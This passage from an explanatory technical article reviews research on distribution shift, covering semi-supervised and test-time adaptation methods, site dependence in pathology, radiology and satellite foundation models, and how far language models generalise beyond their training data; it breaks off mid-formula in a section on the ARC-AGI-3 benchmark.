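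### Why the gains did not spread

Faulty implementations are unlikely to explain the poor results on *WILDS*. When Sagawa and colleagues tested the same code on DomainNet, a standard benchmark, with a shift from photographs to sketches, every method except CORAL beat ordinary training. Researchers had mostly developed and tested such methods on shifts like this, from photographs to drawings or between sets of digits, and success on them did not predict success on *WILDS*.

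Sagawa and colleagues attribute much of the difference to augmentation. FixMatch, Noisy Student and SwAV all rely on changing an input without changing its label. Researchers know many such changes for photographs, but cropping a picture of a wheat field can remove some of the wheat heads the model is supposed to find, and the changes available for molecules and text are less well developed. The usual augmentations had no effect on the wealth-prediction images, which have seven colour channels instead of three.

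The timing of the pseudo-labels may explain why Noisy Student succeeded on two datasets where FixMatch failed, although both methods use pseudo-labels and distorted images. FixMatch starts producing pseudo-labels while the network is still inaccurate, so the network then trains on its own early mistakes. Noisy Student produces them only after the teacher network has finished training. Sagawa and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the timing alone.

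Each camera trap has its own background and lighting, so the unlabelled images were not similar enough to the labelled or test images to help much. The original tests of FixMatch, by contrast, used labelled and unlabelled images from the same distribution.

For the two text datasets, the scores measure how well a model does on comments that mention particular demographic groups, or for the reviewers it serves worst, so the shift is closer to an in-support one. More text of the same kind may therefore add little. Even true labels for the extra text improved the scores by only 2.8 and 2.2 points. Continuing BERT's pretraining on the unlabelled comments and reviews did not help, perhaps because BERT had already learned from similar text.

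### Adapting while the model is in use

The methods in *WILDS* need a collection of unlabelled data before training. Test-time adaptation instead adjusts a trained model as new inputs arrive, without labels and without access to the original training data. The usual signal is the entropy of the model's prediction,

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$. With two classes, a prediction of 60% to 40% has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 99% to 1% has an entropy of 0.06. A method called Tent lowers the entropy by adjusting the network's normalisation layers, which rescale its features. But lower entropy only means more confidence. A model that confidently gives every image the same label has an entropy near zero.

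*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 methods on CLIP. On average, lower entropy went with higher accuracy, with a correlation of $-0.93$ across batches of images. But adaptation became harmful when adjustments accumulated. One method tunes the text prompt to each image and then resets it. Without the reset, the model did well on the first 500 images, but its accuracy fell below 10% within four blocks of 500 and ended near 3%. Early mistakes altered the prompt, which led to more mistakes. Regular resets limited the decline, which was worse when the resets were further apart.

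The table shows average accuracy for some of the methods on three kinds of test. The natural shifts are four variants of ImageNet, including sketches and other renditions. The specialised tasks are ten datasets of car models, flowers, textures, satellite images and similar subjects. The corrupted images have added noise, blur or similar damage.

| Method | What it adjusts | Natural shifts | Specialised tasks | Corrupted images |
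|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | Nothing | 57.2% | 63.8% | 25.5% |
| Tent | Normalisation layers | 57.6% | 64.3% | 26.9% |
| DeYO | Normalisation layers, with a stricter choice of images to learn from | 57.9% | 64.3% | 35.0% |
| TPS | The text features of each class | 63.0% | 65.2% | 27.4% |
| OnZeta | An estimate of the class proportions, kept outside the network | 59.9% | 69.4% | 29.4% |

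No method performed best on all three. Huang and colleagues argue that the best choice depends on what the shift changes. Noise and blur disturb the low-level statistics that normalisation layers control, so adjusting those layers helps. Specialised tasks may involve classes CLIP recognises poorly, and a method that gathers information from many test images can estimate how those classes are distributed.

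A poor match between method and data can greatly reduce accuracy. Two methods scored about 4% on the corrupted images, far below CLIP without any adaptation. On one set of satellite images, OnZeta raised accuracy from 42% to 58%, while six other methods lowered it to below 40%. Accuracy also depended on the learning rate. For two methods that Huang and colleagues examined closely, the gap between the best and worst rates was 5.3 points for one and 7.1 for the other, and a developer without labels has no direct way to tell which rate is best.

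A further test varied how often each class occurred as the images arrived. In use, images of the same class often come in runs, as when a camera trap photographs one herd for an hour. Most methods stayed close to zero-shot CLIP and did worse as the runs became longer. Two methods designed for such streams, StatA and MOON, improved because they classify a batch of images together and use the fact that a few classes dominate it. When each class arrived separately, StatA reached 53.5% and MOON 71.0%. Their advantage depends on that pattern, so this is another case of unlabelled data helping through an assumption about the shift.

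### Unlabelled data or a pretrained model?

Many of these methods date from when researchers trained image networks from scratch. Would a developer with few labels now do better to collect unlabelled data or start from a pretrained model?

Oliver and colleagues had already made this comparison in 2018. They pretrained their network on ImageNet photographs shrunk to the size of CIFAR-10 images, then fine-tuned it on the 4,000 labelled images. Its error rate was 12.1%, against 13.1% for the best semi-supervised method. Removing 252 ImageNet classes that resembled those in CIFAR-10 raised the error to 12.9%, so some of the advantage came from the overlap between the two datasets. Pretraining on ImageNet gave no convincing results on SVHN, a dataset of digits, where the best semi-supervised methods had cut the error by more than half.

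Lv, Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison using CLIP in *Unlabeled Data or Pre-trained Model* (2025). They adapted CLIP to each task by learning a text prompt from the labelled images, and compared its results with those published for semi-supervised methods.

| Task | Best semi-supervised result | CLIP with a learned prompt |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40 labels | 88.6% | 86.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | 95.7% | 93.9% |
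| CIFAR-100, 400 labels | 55.7% | 60.3% |
| STL-10, 1,000 labels | 94.8% | 98.6% |
| ImageNet | 71.5% (10% of the labels) | 74.0% (2% of the labels) |

CLIP did better on STL-10 and ImageNet, which have larger images, and mostly did worse on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels. Lv and colleagues confirmed the effect of image size by shrinking the STL-10 images. CLIP with a learned prompt scored 98.6% at 96 by 96 pixels and 77.0% at 16 by 16.

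CLIP also did clearly better than semi-supervised methods when the unlabelled data contained classes missing from the labelled data. With CIFAR-10 images as labelled data and CIFAR-100 images as unlabelled data, the best semi-supervised method scored 80.1%, while CLIP, which did not use the unlabelled images, scored 92.3%. A developer who doubts that the unlabelled data fit the task can leave them out and still do well, provided CLIP works well on that kind of image.

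Lv and colleagues also conclude that semi-supervised learning is better when classes have vague meanings, such as a "device" class that includes both abacuses and acoustic guitars. The evidence is doubtful because the paper's accuracies for CLIP on this dataset are identical, down to the standard errors, to those for an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, which suggests a copying mistake.

A more general weakness of the comparison is that the two sides used different networks. CLIP's pretraining gave it an advantage, so its lead doesn't show that unlabelled data would add nothing to CLIP. In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) address this by starting every method from the same pretrained model, either CLIP or DINOv2, which was pretrained by self-supervision. They chose six tasks on which frozen pretrained features do badly,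 including grading eye disease, counting objects and judging distances in road scenes, and tested each with two amounts of labelled data.

Fine-tuning on the labelled images alone often matched or beat the semi-supervised methods. The researchers suspect that noisy pseudo-labels damage the pretrained features when training can change every weight. Updating only a small part of the network improved both the semi-supervised methods and training on labels alone. With DINOv2 and LoRA, a common technique for such limited updates, average accuracy was 56.0% using labelled images alone, 47.6% with FixMatch, and 50.2% with the best of the three newer semi-supervised methods.

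The results behind these averages differ greatly between tasks. On satellite scenes with two labelled images per class, one semi-supervised method raised DINOv2's accuracy from 63.1% to 87.4%, but on the road scenes with ten labels per class, it lowered accuracy from 71.7% to 39.8%. Unlabelled data can still greatly improve a strong pretrained model, but the average is a poor guide to whether they will on a particular task.

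Zhang and colleagues found a more consistent way to combine the two. They fine-tuned CLIP and DINOv2 on the labelled images, each with two techniques that limit how much the model is updated, and combined the four resulting models' votes on every unlabelled image. If three models predict "healthy" and one predicts "diseased", the pseudo-label is 75% healthy and 25% diseased. They then trained the original pretrained model on all these pseudo-labels, including the uncertain ones.

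This raised average accuracy by 4.8 to 9.9 points over labelled images alone, depending on the model and the update technique. When a model learned only from its own pseudo-labels, the average changed by between $-3.1$ and $+1.1$ points. Most of the benefit therefore came from combining models that make different mistakes. The unlabelled images let one pretrained model learn from the others, and the final model is still a single network.

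Both 2025 comparisons drew the labelled, unlabelled and test images for a task from the same collection in most of their experiments, so they mainly tested how well the methods handle a shortage of labels. Slides from a new hospital would have a stain that was absent from the labelled slides used to train the four voting models. If all four models made the same error on that stain, their votes would agree on the wrong diagnosis.

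## Pretrained models in new hospitals, new regions and later years

Developers in several fields now pretrain large models on images from their own field instead of general web photographs. In pathology, these foundation models learn by self-supervision from up to three million slides, and a developer then trains a small classifier on their features. Training on slides from many laboratories could make a model ignore differences in stain, but the model may instead learn to recognise each laboratory's stain, because self-supervision trains it to capture any recurring structure in the images.

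### Reading the hospital from the features

To find out which of these happens, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten pathology models. They took 2,000 patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection, covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch they found the 50 others with the most similar features, and over all patches they calculated a robustness index:

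$$R = \frac{\text{number of neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{number of neighbours from the same centre}}.$$

If 30 of a typical patch's 50 neighbours share its cancer type and 25 share its centre, $R$ is 1.2. Virchow2 was the only model to score above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h scored 0.93 and Phikon-v2 0.74.

Even an index of 1 is a low standard. In this dataset, two patches drawn at random have about a 21% chance of sharing a cancer type and the same chance of sharing a centre, so features with no information would also score about 1.

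A simple classifier trained on a pretrained model's features correctly predicted which centre a patch came from 93% to 99% of the time, depending on the model, but the cancer type only 69% to 83% of the time. The centre also caused mistakes. When a nearest-neighbour classifier using Phikon-v2 features confused breast and colon cancer, the closest patch behind the wrong vote came from the same centre as the misclassified patch in more than 95% of cases, compared with the 20% expected if centres made no difference. Logistic regression could in principle have ignored the features that identify the centre, but it tended to fail on the same patches.

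Still, a model can encode where a slide came from and generalise better than other models. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) tested seven models on grading prostate cancer, using nine slides from nine patients at one institution. HistoEncoder, which was trained only on prostate tissue, had features that identified the slide most accurately (90%), yet it was also the most accurate on slides left out of training (60%). Virchow2 was only 47% accurate on those slides, although it had the best index in the study by de Jong and colleagues.

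Every model scored 20 to 27 points lower on a different slide than on held-out patches from a slide it had trained on. Nine slides are too few to rank the models with confidence, but such a large loss within one institution suggests that some apparent differences between hospitals may be differences between patients or slides.

### When diagnosis and hospital compete

PathoROB, a benchmark by Kömen and colleagues, covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, as Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*. It uses a revised index that counts only the neighbours for which diagnosis and centre disagree:

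$$RI = \frac{SO}{SO + OS}.$$

$SO$ is the number of neighbours with the same class from another centre, and $OS$ is the number with another class from the same centre. If $SO$ is 30 and $OS$ is 10, the index is 0.75. The index excludes neighbours with the same class from the same centre, which the earlier ratio counts in both its numerator and denominator.

Ebbert and Della Corte report that Kömen and colleagues scored 20 models on a robustness index. Scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, so no model was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692). Kömen and colleagues also combined stain normalisation, which recolours slides to look alike, with batch correction, which adjusts the features to remove differences between centres. Accuracy still dropped across centres.

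The correlation with training data doesn't show that training on more slides makes a model more robust, because the models also differ in design and in which slides they were trained on. In the comparison by de Jong and colleagues, Phikon had a higher robustness index than Phikon-v2 (0.84 against 0.74), although Phikon was trained on 40 million image tiles and Phikon-v2 on 460 million.

The revised index has a weakness too, because it ignores patches with no neighbours of either informative kind. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found that this excludes many patches. On Camelyon, the lymph-node collection that also supplied the tumour patches in *WILDS*, only 10% to 46% of patches counted, depending on the model, so two models' scores could be based on different sets of patches.

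Grisi and colleagues instead give every patch a margin. They find its five nearest neighbours of each informative kind, however far away, and compare the average distances:

$$m = \frac{d^{OS} - d^{SO}}{d^{OS} + d^{SO}}.$$

The margin is positive if patches with the same diagnosis from other centres are closer than patches with a different diagnosis from the same centre. If the former are at a distance of 0.3 and the latter at 0.2, the margin is $-0.2$.

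On Camelyon, 13 of 20 pathology models had a positive median margin, but in every model the centre outweighed the diagnosis for some patches, from 9% of patches in the best model to 99% in the worst. DINOv2-B, which was pretrained on ordinary photographs, had a higher median margin than 11 of the 20, although all 20 were better than it at telling tumour from normal tissue. Pretraining on pathology slides therefore made the features more informative about tumours but did not reliably make them less dependent on the hospital.

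Grisi and colleagues tested whether a poor margin predicts worse classification by training classifiers on data in which they gradually strengthened the correlation between centre and diagnosis. Models with higher margins lost less accuracy. The rank correlation was between 0.88 and 0.93 on three collections when the test centres had also supplied training data, and between 0.64 and 0.85 when they had not. The weaker relationship at unseen centres makes sense, because a classifier can fail there for reasons other than the correlation added to the training data. The margin is a useful warning before training, but a hospital would still need to test the finished classifier on its own slides.

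### Training a model to ignore stain and scanner

Pretraining on many slides isn't enough to make a model's output independent of the laboratory that prepared the slide, so researchers have tried training models directly for this. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a method that needs no diagnoses. It uses PLISM, a public set of tissue samples prepared with 13 stains and scanned on seven machines, which gives 91 versions of each of 16,278 locations.

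At each step, the method picks two combinations of stain and scanner, $a$ and $b$, and 900 locations. For a patch at location $i$ under $a$, the model has to find the matching patch under $b$. The loss has the same form as CLIP's, with the 900 patches under $b$ in place of the captions, except that it reweights some of the wrong answers. All 900 candidates have the same stain and come from the same scanner, so the model can't use either to find the match and has to rely on the tissue. Training changes only added weights, which amount to less than 5% of the size of the network.

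The researchers applied the method to seven pathology models, and the PathoROB index rose for all of them. It rose from 0.470 to 0.836 for Phikon-v2 and from 0.861 to 0.909 for Virchow2, which had started highest. However, they used PathoROB to decide when to stop training, so these gains are probably overstated.

Matching on stains and scanners left out of training is a fairer test, although the tissue locations were the same as in training. Given 256 candidates, the models found the right match across scanners 75% to 98% of the time before the extra training and at least 99% after it. Across stains, they found it 56% to 83% of the time before and 88% to 93% after.

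Although the index rose, nearest-neighbour accuracy on PathoROB, averaged over its three collections, changed by half a percentage point or less. On a separate set of 38 slide-classification tasks, the models' average AUC rose by 0.009 to 0.038. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

However, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons on one set of TCGA tasks, by an average of 5 points. The models may have lost a shortcut that had helped them on TCGA, where each cancer type can be tied to particular contributing sites, or they may have lost real information about the tissue. The experiments don't show which. Confidence also became a less accurate guide to correctness for four of the seven models.

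Confidence matters because a clinic usually acts on a fixed threshold. Suppose a new scanner lowers every patient's score by 0.1. The order of the patients, and therefore the AUC, stays the same, but a patient who would have scored 0.55 now scores 0.45 and falls below a threshold of 0.5. The same paper cites a controlled study by Thiringer and colleagues (2026) that scanned identical slides on different machines and found that confidence shifted while AUC stayed largely stable. In that study, neither a model's size nor the scale of its pretraining reliably predicted its robustness.

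Filiot and colleagues report that fine-tuning ten models produced similar gains, raising the average index from 0.72 to 0.87 with no observed trade-off. But as of September 2026, their preprint did not describe the training data or the objective, so other researchers could not reproduce the procedure.

Some tasks may need less intervention. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner. It found "encouraging robustness", particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. Adding a few such labelled slides could be easier for a hospital than adapting the pretrained model.

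### Radiology: higher accuracy and a slightly smaller loss

Radiology provides a more favourable case. In *nnFoundation*, Ulrich Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) pretrained two models on 2.1 million three-dimensional CT, MRI and PET scans from 125 sources by hiding parts of each scan and having the models reconstruct them. To test robustness, they fine-tuned models to outline structures in one dataset and tested them on another. They used seven such pairs of datasets, which could differ in site, scanner, imaging protocol and patients.

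The study used the Dice score to measure how much the model's outline overlapped with the expert's. If the model and the expert each mark 100 points and 75 of these coincide, the score is 75. The table compares the study's convolutional model with a model trained from scratch and two earlier pretrained models. Two of the figures for the model trained from scratch are approximate because they are calculated from its score under shift and the share of its performance that it retained.

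| Model | Same dataset | New dataset | Points lost | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnFoundation (convolutional) | 84.4 | 74.9 | 9.5 | 88.8% |
| Trained from scratch | about 80.5 | 70.4 | about 10 | 87.4% |
| Merlin | 81.4 | 70.5 | 10.9 | 86.7% |
| CURIA | 71.7 | 62.7 | 9.0 | 87.5% |

The new model scored 4.5 points higher under shift than a model trained from scratch. Most of that lead comes from its higher score before the shift. If it had kept only 87.4% of that score, as the model trained from scratch did, it would still have reached about 73.8, a lead of 3.4 points. Better retention accounts for the other 1.1 points. Ulrich Harsy and colleagues did not fit a line through baseline models, so we can't tell whether even those 1.1 points count as effective robustness.

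CURIA lost the fewest points but had by far the lowest score on new data, so a hospital choosing by the size of the drop would pick the worst model in the table. Merlin did no better under shift than a model trained from scratch. Pretraining on medical scans therefore did not guarantee an advantage, and the newer model's advantage came from something else about its data or design.

Ulrich Harsy and colleagues say they can't tell whether the gains come from the number of scans, their variety, the mix of scan types or the way they selected the data. They removed exact copies of the test scans from the pretraining data, but it's unclear how many of the remaining scans came from similar scanners and protocols, and therefore how unfamiliar the "new" datasets were.

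On classification tasks, the pretrained convolutional model did worse than the same network trained from scratch, while a transformer pretrained in the same way improved substantially. At least in a convolutional network, learning to reconstruct missing parts of a scan seems to suit tasks that depend on exact location better than tasks that require a judgement about the whole scan.

### Satellite images: familiar views, unfamiliar conditions

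Pretraining on images of the same kind as the task has so far helped less for satellite images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) compared eight models pretrained on satellite or aerial images with seven pretrained on ordinary images. They froze all the features and trained a linear classifier for each of four datasets. On clean images, the models pretrained on satellite or aerial images averaged 84.7% accuracy, and those pretrained on ordinary images averaged 83.9%. Features from random filters, with no pretraining, reached 73.9%.

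The researchers then simulated clouds, sensor noise and blur from the satellite's motion, at five levels of severity. The table gives the average accuracy over all 16 sets of features.

| Corruption | Clean images | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and shadow | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 84% | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 84% | 66% | 47% |

Lehmann and colleagues conclude that pretraining on satellite images made models no more stable than pretraining on ordinary images. The results at severity 5, the highest level, are weak evidence about the models, because cloud covers the whole image and may hide what the classifier is supposed to identify. A good model should at least become less confident on such images.

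Most models stayed too confident, especially those pretrained on satellite images. On the two datasets where every model received the same colour channels, the average gap between confidence and accuracy under moderate cloud was 44 points for the satellite group and 25 points for the others. On clean images, the gap was about 2 points for both groups.

The models' features may explain this. Under corruption, the satellite models' features changed less in arrangement, scoring about 0.82 on a similarity scale where 1 means unchanged, against 0.61 for the other group. Yet they lost just as much of the information needed for the task. The classifier may have given confident answers because the features it received still looked normal. The evidence is a correlation across 15 models, and the researchers treat the explanation as a hypothesis. It also suggests caution about the pathology indices,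 since features can remain stable when conditions change without being useful under the new conditions.

Rankings on clean images were a poor guide to which model to choose. Under moderate cloud, the correlation between clean and shifted rankings (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.39 for accuracy and 0.07, or almost none, for the quality of the models' confidence. Two common remedies, rescaling the confidence on clean data and averaging several classifiers, did not fix the problem.

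These shifts are all synthetic, and the scenes come from the same regions and sensors. On the land-use images in *WILDS*, where place and date really change, CLIP pretraining added some effective robustness but ImageNet pretraining did not. Neither the synthetic tests nor the *WILDS* results support choosing a model because it was pretrained on satellite images.

### Later years

Data from later years can include new buildings, images from new scanners or different proportions of familiar cases. Pretraining on varied data may prepare a model for some of these changes. But the right answer can also change for inputs that look the same as before, which is called concept shift. For example, a warehouse converted into a sports hall may keep the same roof, so its land-use label changes even though it looks the same in satellite images.

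No collection of older data can reveal such a change, however large it is. Let $f_0$ be the labelling rule when the training data were collected and $f_t$ the rule at a later time $t$. For any model $h$, the later error satisfies

$$\epsilon_t(h) \ge \Pr_t[f_t(x) \ne f_0(x)] - \Pr_t[h(x) \ne f_0(x)].$$

A model is wrong wherever the rule has changed and the model still follows the old one. Suppose that 10% of the later inputs have new labels and that the model departs from the old rule on 4% of all later inputs. Its error is then at least 6%. More training data from the earlier period may bring the model closer to the old rule, but this raises the minimum error. A model that had learned the old rule perfectly would be wrong on exactly 10% of the later inputs.

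Unlabelled images from the later period don't remove this limit either. Developers therefore can't rely on broader pretraining to correct for a model's age, as they might for unfamiliar inputs. Even a model pretrained on every type of roof could still give an answer that was right last year but is now wrong.

An image's date isn't enough to identify which kind of change has occurred. In the *WILDS* land-use task, for example, adding images with their true labels helped far more than adding them without labels, but the labels could have helped with new scenery, rare regions or changed meanings.

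### Updating a model by continued pretraining

When data change, developers can continue pretraining an existing model on newer data instead of training a new one. The problems this can correct depend on what the newer data contain. If a hospital continues self-supervised pretraining on its latest slides, the model learns how those slides look but not which diagnoses pathologists now give them. Captioned images also include the names people currently use for things, so a model like CLIP can learn a new association between image and label from later captions without separate labelling.

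The main cost is forgetting, a loss of performance on older data. A model with a single weight $w$ shows the trade-off. Suppose the old data have error $(w - a)^2$ and the new data have error $(w - b)^2$. Training only on the new data moves the weight all the way from $a$ to $b$. If a share $r$ of the training examples comes from the old data, a practice called replay, training settles at

$$w = r\,a + (1 - r)\,b.$$

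The error on the old data is then $(1-r)^2(a-b)^2$, and the error on the new data is $r^2(a-b)^2$. With a quarter of the examples replayed, the model avoids 44% of the forgetting and gives up only 6% of the improvement on new data.

A large network has so many weights that training on a new scanner's images may mainly change ones that matter little for older images. The model can then learn the new images and forget little. But if the correct label for the same input has changed, the model cannot fit both labels, and replaying the old one would preserve a mistake. A developer therefore has to decide which old data are still correct before replaying them.

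The contrastive training on PLISM is a small example of such an update. It used no replay, and the models were best after only 100 to 200 training steps. This training made the features much less dependent on the laboratory, but scores on TCGA tasks then fell. Replay might have prevented some of that loss, though it could also have brought back any shortcut that the training had removed. Andreassen and colleagues used replay during fine-tuning and found that keeping old skills does not guarantee robustness.

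Pretraining can reduce the work of updating a model, even if the model still needs updating. Ulrich Harsy and colleagues found that their convolutional model kept 99% of its usual score on 34 outlining tasks when they cut fine-tuning to 15% of the normal schedule. With only ten labelled scans, it scored an average of 3 Dice points higher than a model trained from scratch. A hospital that replaces its scanner or revises its criteria could adapt such a model quickly if someone labels the new scans under the current criteria.

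## Whether large language models escape the dependence

When a hospital revises its criteria, its image classifier needs new labels and more training. A user of a large language model can instead write the new criteria into the prompt, and the model may follow them with no change to its weights. Such models are also trained on much of the public web, so a report that is unfamiliar to a classifier trained at one hospital probably resembles something in the language model's training data. Even if a task is new, the model may solve it by combining steps it has learned. On this view, few inputs remain outside the support of the training data, and a few sentences in the prompt can handle the rest.

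### Early evidence from pretrained text models

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) gave early support for this view in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. They trained 13 models on one kind of text and tested them on another, using seven datasets of reviews, news and other writing. When the task was to judge how similar two sentences are, an LSTM (an older type of network) lost over 35% of its score on the new text, while the pretrained model RoBERTa improved slightly. They also trained BERT on telephone transcripts to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 81.4% on other telephone transcripts, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations.

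Larger versions of the same models did not have smaller drops in performance, but RoBERTa was more robust than BERT, and its pretraining data were larger and more diverse. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because BERT learned from roughly 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and was still more robust than models using GloVe, an older set of word representations learned from about 840 billion.

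These figures are simple drops in performance, with no baseline for measuring effective robustness. The shifts were also mostly changes of topic or style. BERT did much worse when Tu and colleagues tested it on HANS, so pretraining helped much more with a change of genre than with a spurious correlation.

### Learning a task from its prompt

BERT needed fine-tuning for each task. Later language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without changing their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. One theory treats it as a form of Bayesian inference, in which pretraining supplies a range of possible tasks and the examples narrow that range.

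Suppose a model's pretraining contained only two rules for numbers, doubling and adding two. The example 2 → 4 fits both rules, and 3 → 6 rules out adding two. If the true rule is squaring, the examples are 2 → 4 and 3 → 9, and neither known rule fits the second. If the model allows for some noise, it will choose doubling, which comes closer, and predict 10 for the input 5 instead of 25. More examples of squaring can't help, because the model gives that rule zero probability.

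Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, proved what a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can achieve in this setting. Let $\pi$ be the distribution of pretraining tasks and $\mu$ the distribution of tasks in use. The ideal learner $g_\pi$ predicts the average answer to a query, given the examples in the prompt and the pretraining tasks. The transformer's excess error is at most

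$$4R\sqrt{\big(\chi^2(\mu,\pi)+1\big)\,\mathcal{E}} \;+\; 2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(\text{prediction of } g_\pi - \text{best possible prediction})^2\big].$$

$R$ limits the size of the answers, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures how much worse the transformer is than $g_\pi$ on the pretraining tasks. The second term is the error that even the ideal learner makes with so few examples. For separate types of task $t$, the shift enters through

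$$\chi^2(\mu,\pi) + 1 = \sum_t \frac{\mu(t)^2}{\pi(t)}.$$

If one type makes up 1% of the pretraining tasks but 100% of the tasks in use, this sum is 100, so the first term is ten times what it would be without a shift. A larger transformer with enough pretraining data can make $\mathcal{E}$ small enough to compensate. But if that type never occurred in pretraining, the sum is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

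Ma and colleagues also show that the transformer adapts to task difficulty, needing fewer examples for easier tasks. Their guarantees cover every task in the support of the pretraining distribution, which favours the optimistic view if that support is wide enough. But the theorems concern numerical prediction, and nobody can list the tasks in the support of a web-scale text collection.

The shape of the pretraining distribution matters as well as its support. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) compares light-tailed task distributions, where unusual tasks are extremely rare, with heavy-tailed ones, where they are more common. If each task is described by a single number, a million tasks drawn from a standard normal distribution would almost certainly include none more than 6 units from the centre. A million drawn from Student's t-distribution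 with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed, would include about 9,000.

Heavier tails in the distribution of pretraining tasks make it easier for the model to identify the right task from the prompt after a shift. But they worsen generalisation when the model has few pretraining tasks, so a developer can't simply add unusual tasks without also collecting more data. Experiments on numerical sequences supported both effects. Azizian and Hasan also cite three studies in which in-context learning extrapolated only to a limited extent to tasks outside the pretraining distribution.

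### Accuracy that follows frequency

Even when a task lies within the support of the training data, accuracy can depend on how common the task is in that data. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted this from the fact that language models learn by predicting the next word of internet text. They expected higher accuracy on common tasks and likely answers, even where a fixed rule determines the answer and its likelihood should not matter. The table gives some of their results for GPT-4.

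| Task | What varies | Accuracy in the likelier case | Accuracy in the less likely case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | Likelihood of the answer as text | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Likelihood of the answer as text | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | How common the variant is | 42% | 23% |
| Encode a simple cipher | Likelihood of the input as text | 21% | 11% |

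A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common on the internet than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence written with a shift of 13, but with a shift of 12 it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

Bayes' rule shows how a model can choose a fluent but wrong sentence. Suppose its imperfect decoding favours the correct sentence by 1,000 to 1, but a similar wrong sentence is 10,000 times as likely to appear in text. Multiplying the odds gives 10 to 1 in favour of the wrong sentence. Similarly, CLIP has been found to be more accurate on concepts that occur more often in its pretraining data. In both cases, performance can remain uneven despite wide coverage.

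Training for reasoning weakened the effect but did not remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to work through problems in steps before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. On five pairs of common and rare tasks, it did about equally well on both, whereas earlier models showed large gaps.

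Some of that equality arose because the tests were easy. When every word in a list began with the letter "i", which makes sorting harder, o1-preview was much better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It also formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost perfectly, but generated far more text to do so than for ordinary acronyms.

These models are now at least two years old, so their scores don't show how accurate current models are. The results are better evidence that the effect comes from the training objective, since McCoy and colleagues predicted its direction from that objective and then found it in several models.

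### Reasoning beyond the training examples

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, asked whether models can carry out unfamiliar sequences of steps. They trained models from scratch on strings of letters, so they knew exactly what was in each model's training data. One operation on these strings moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem combines two operations, and the model has to write the intermediate string before the answer.

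The models got both the steps and the answer right every time on combinations from the training data. The table shows the results for two new combinations.

| Combinations in training | Test combination | Correct steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter change twice, letter change then move, move then letter change | Move twice | 100% | 0.01% |
| Letter change then move | Move then letter change | 0% | 100% |

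In the first test, the models had practised both operations but failed to apply the second one twice. In the second, they reached the right answer without following the instructions. They wrote the steps in the order they had learned, which worked only because the order makes no difference (APPLE becomes CCYRN either way). The written reasoning could also be correct when the answer was wrong. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters.

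Increasing model size alone does not seem to solve the problem within the range tested. Zhao and colleagues saw similar behaviour in models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and they report the same trends in two existing models that they fine-tuned, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. All of these are much smaller than the leading models.

A better objection is that the training data were extremely narrow. In one test, the data did not include the second operation, so the models could not have learned what its symbol meant. A web-trained model with a written explanation of the operation has much more information to use. The failure was also easy to repair, since the models quickly generalised to the new combination when it made up only about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data.

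The paper's theorem doesn't settle the matter either. Like the earlier bounds for changed data, it places no limit on the error once the two distributions differ enough, so it is consistent with the failures but doesn't predict them. The experiments show that writing out steps does not by itself make a narrowly trained model reason beyond its data, but they provide less evidence about models with broad pretraining.

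### Unfamiliar games

The best evidence against a lasting dependence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The games have no instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal by acting. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 environments, while the best language model scored 0.37%. A later revision of the foundation's paper gave the best score at launch as 0.50%.

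The scoring rule makes low scores hard to interpret. For each level a model completes, it receives

$$\min\left\{1,\left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{model actions}}\right)^2\right\},$$

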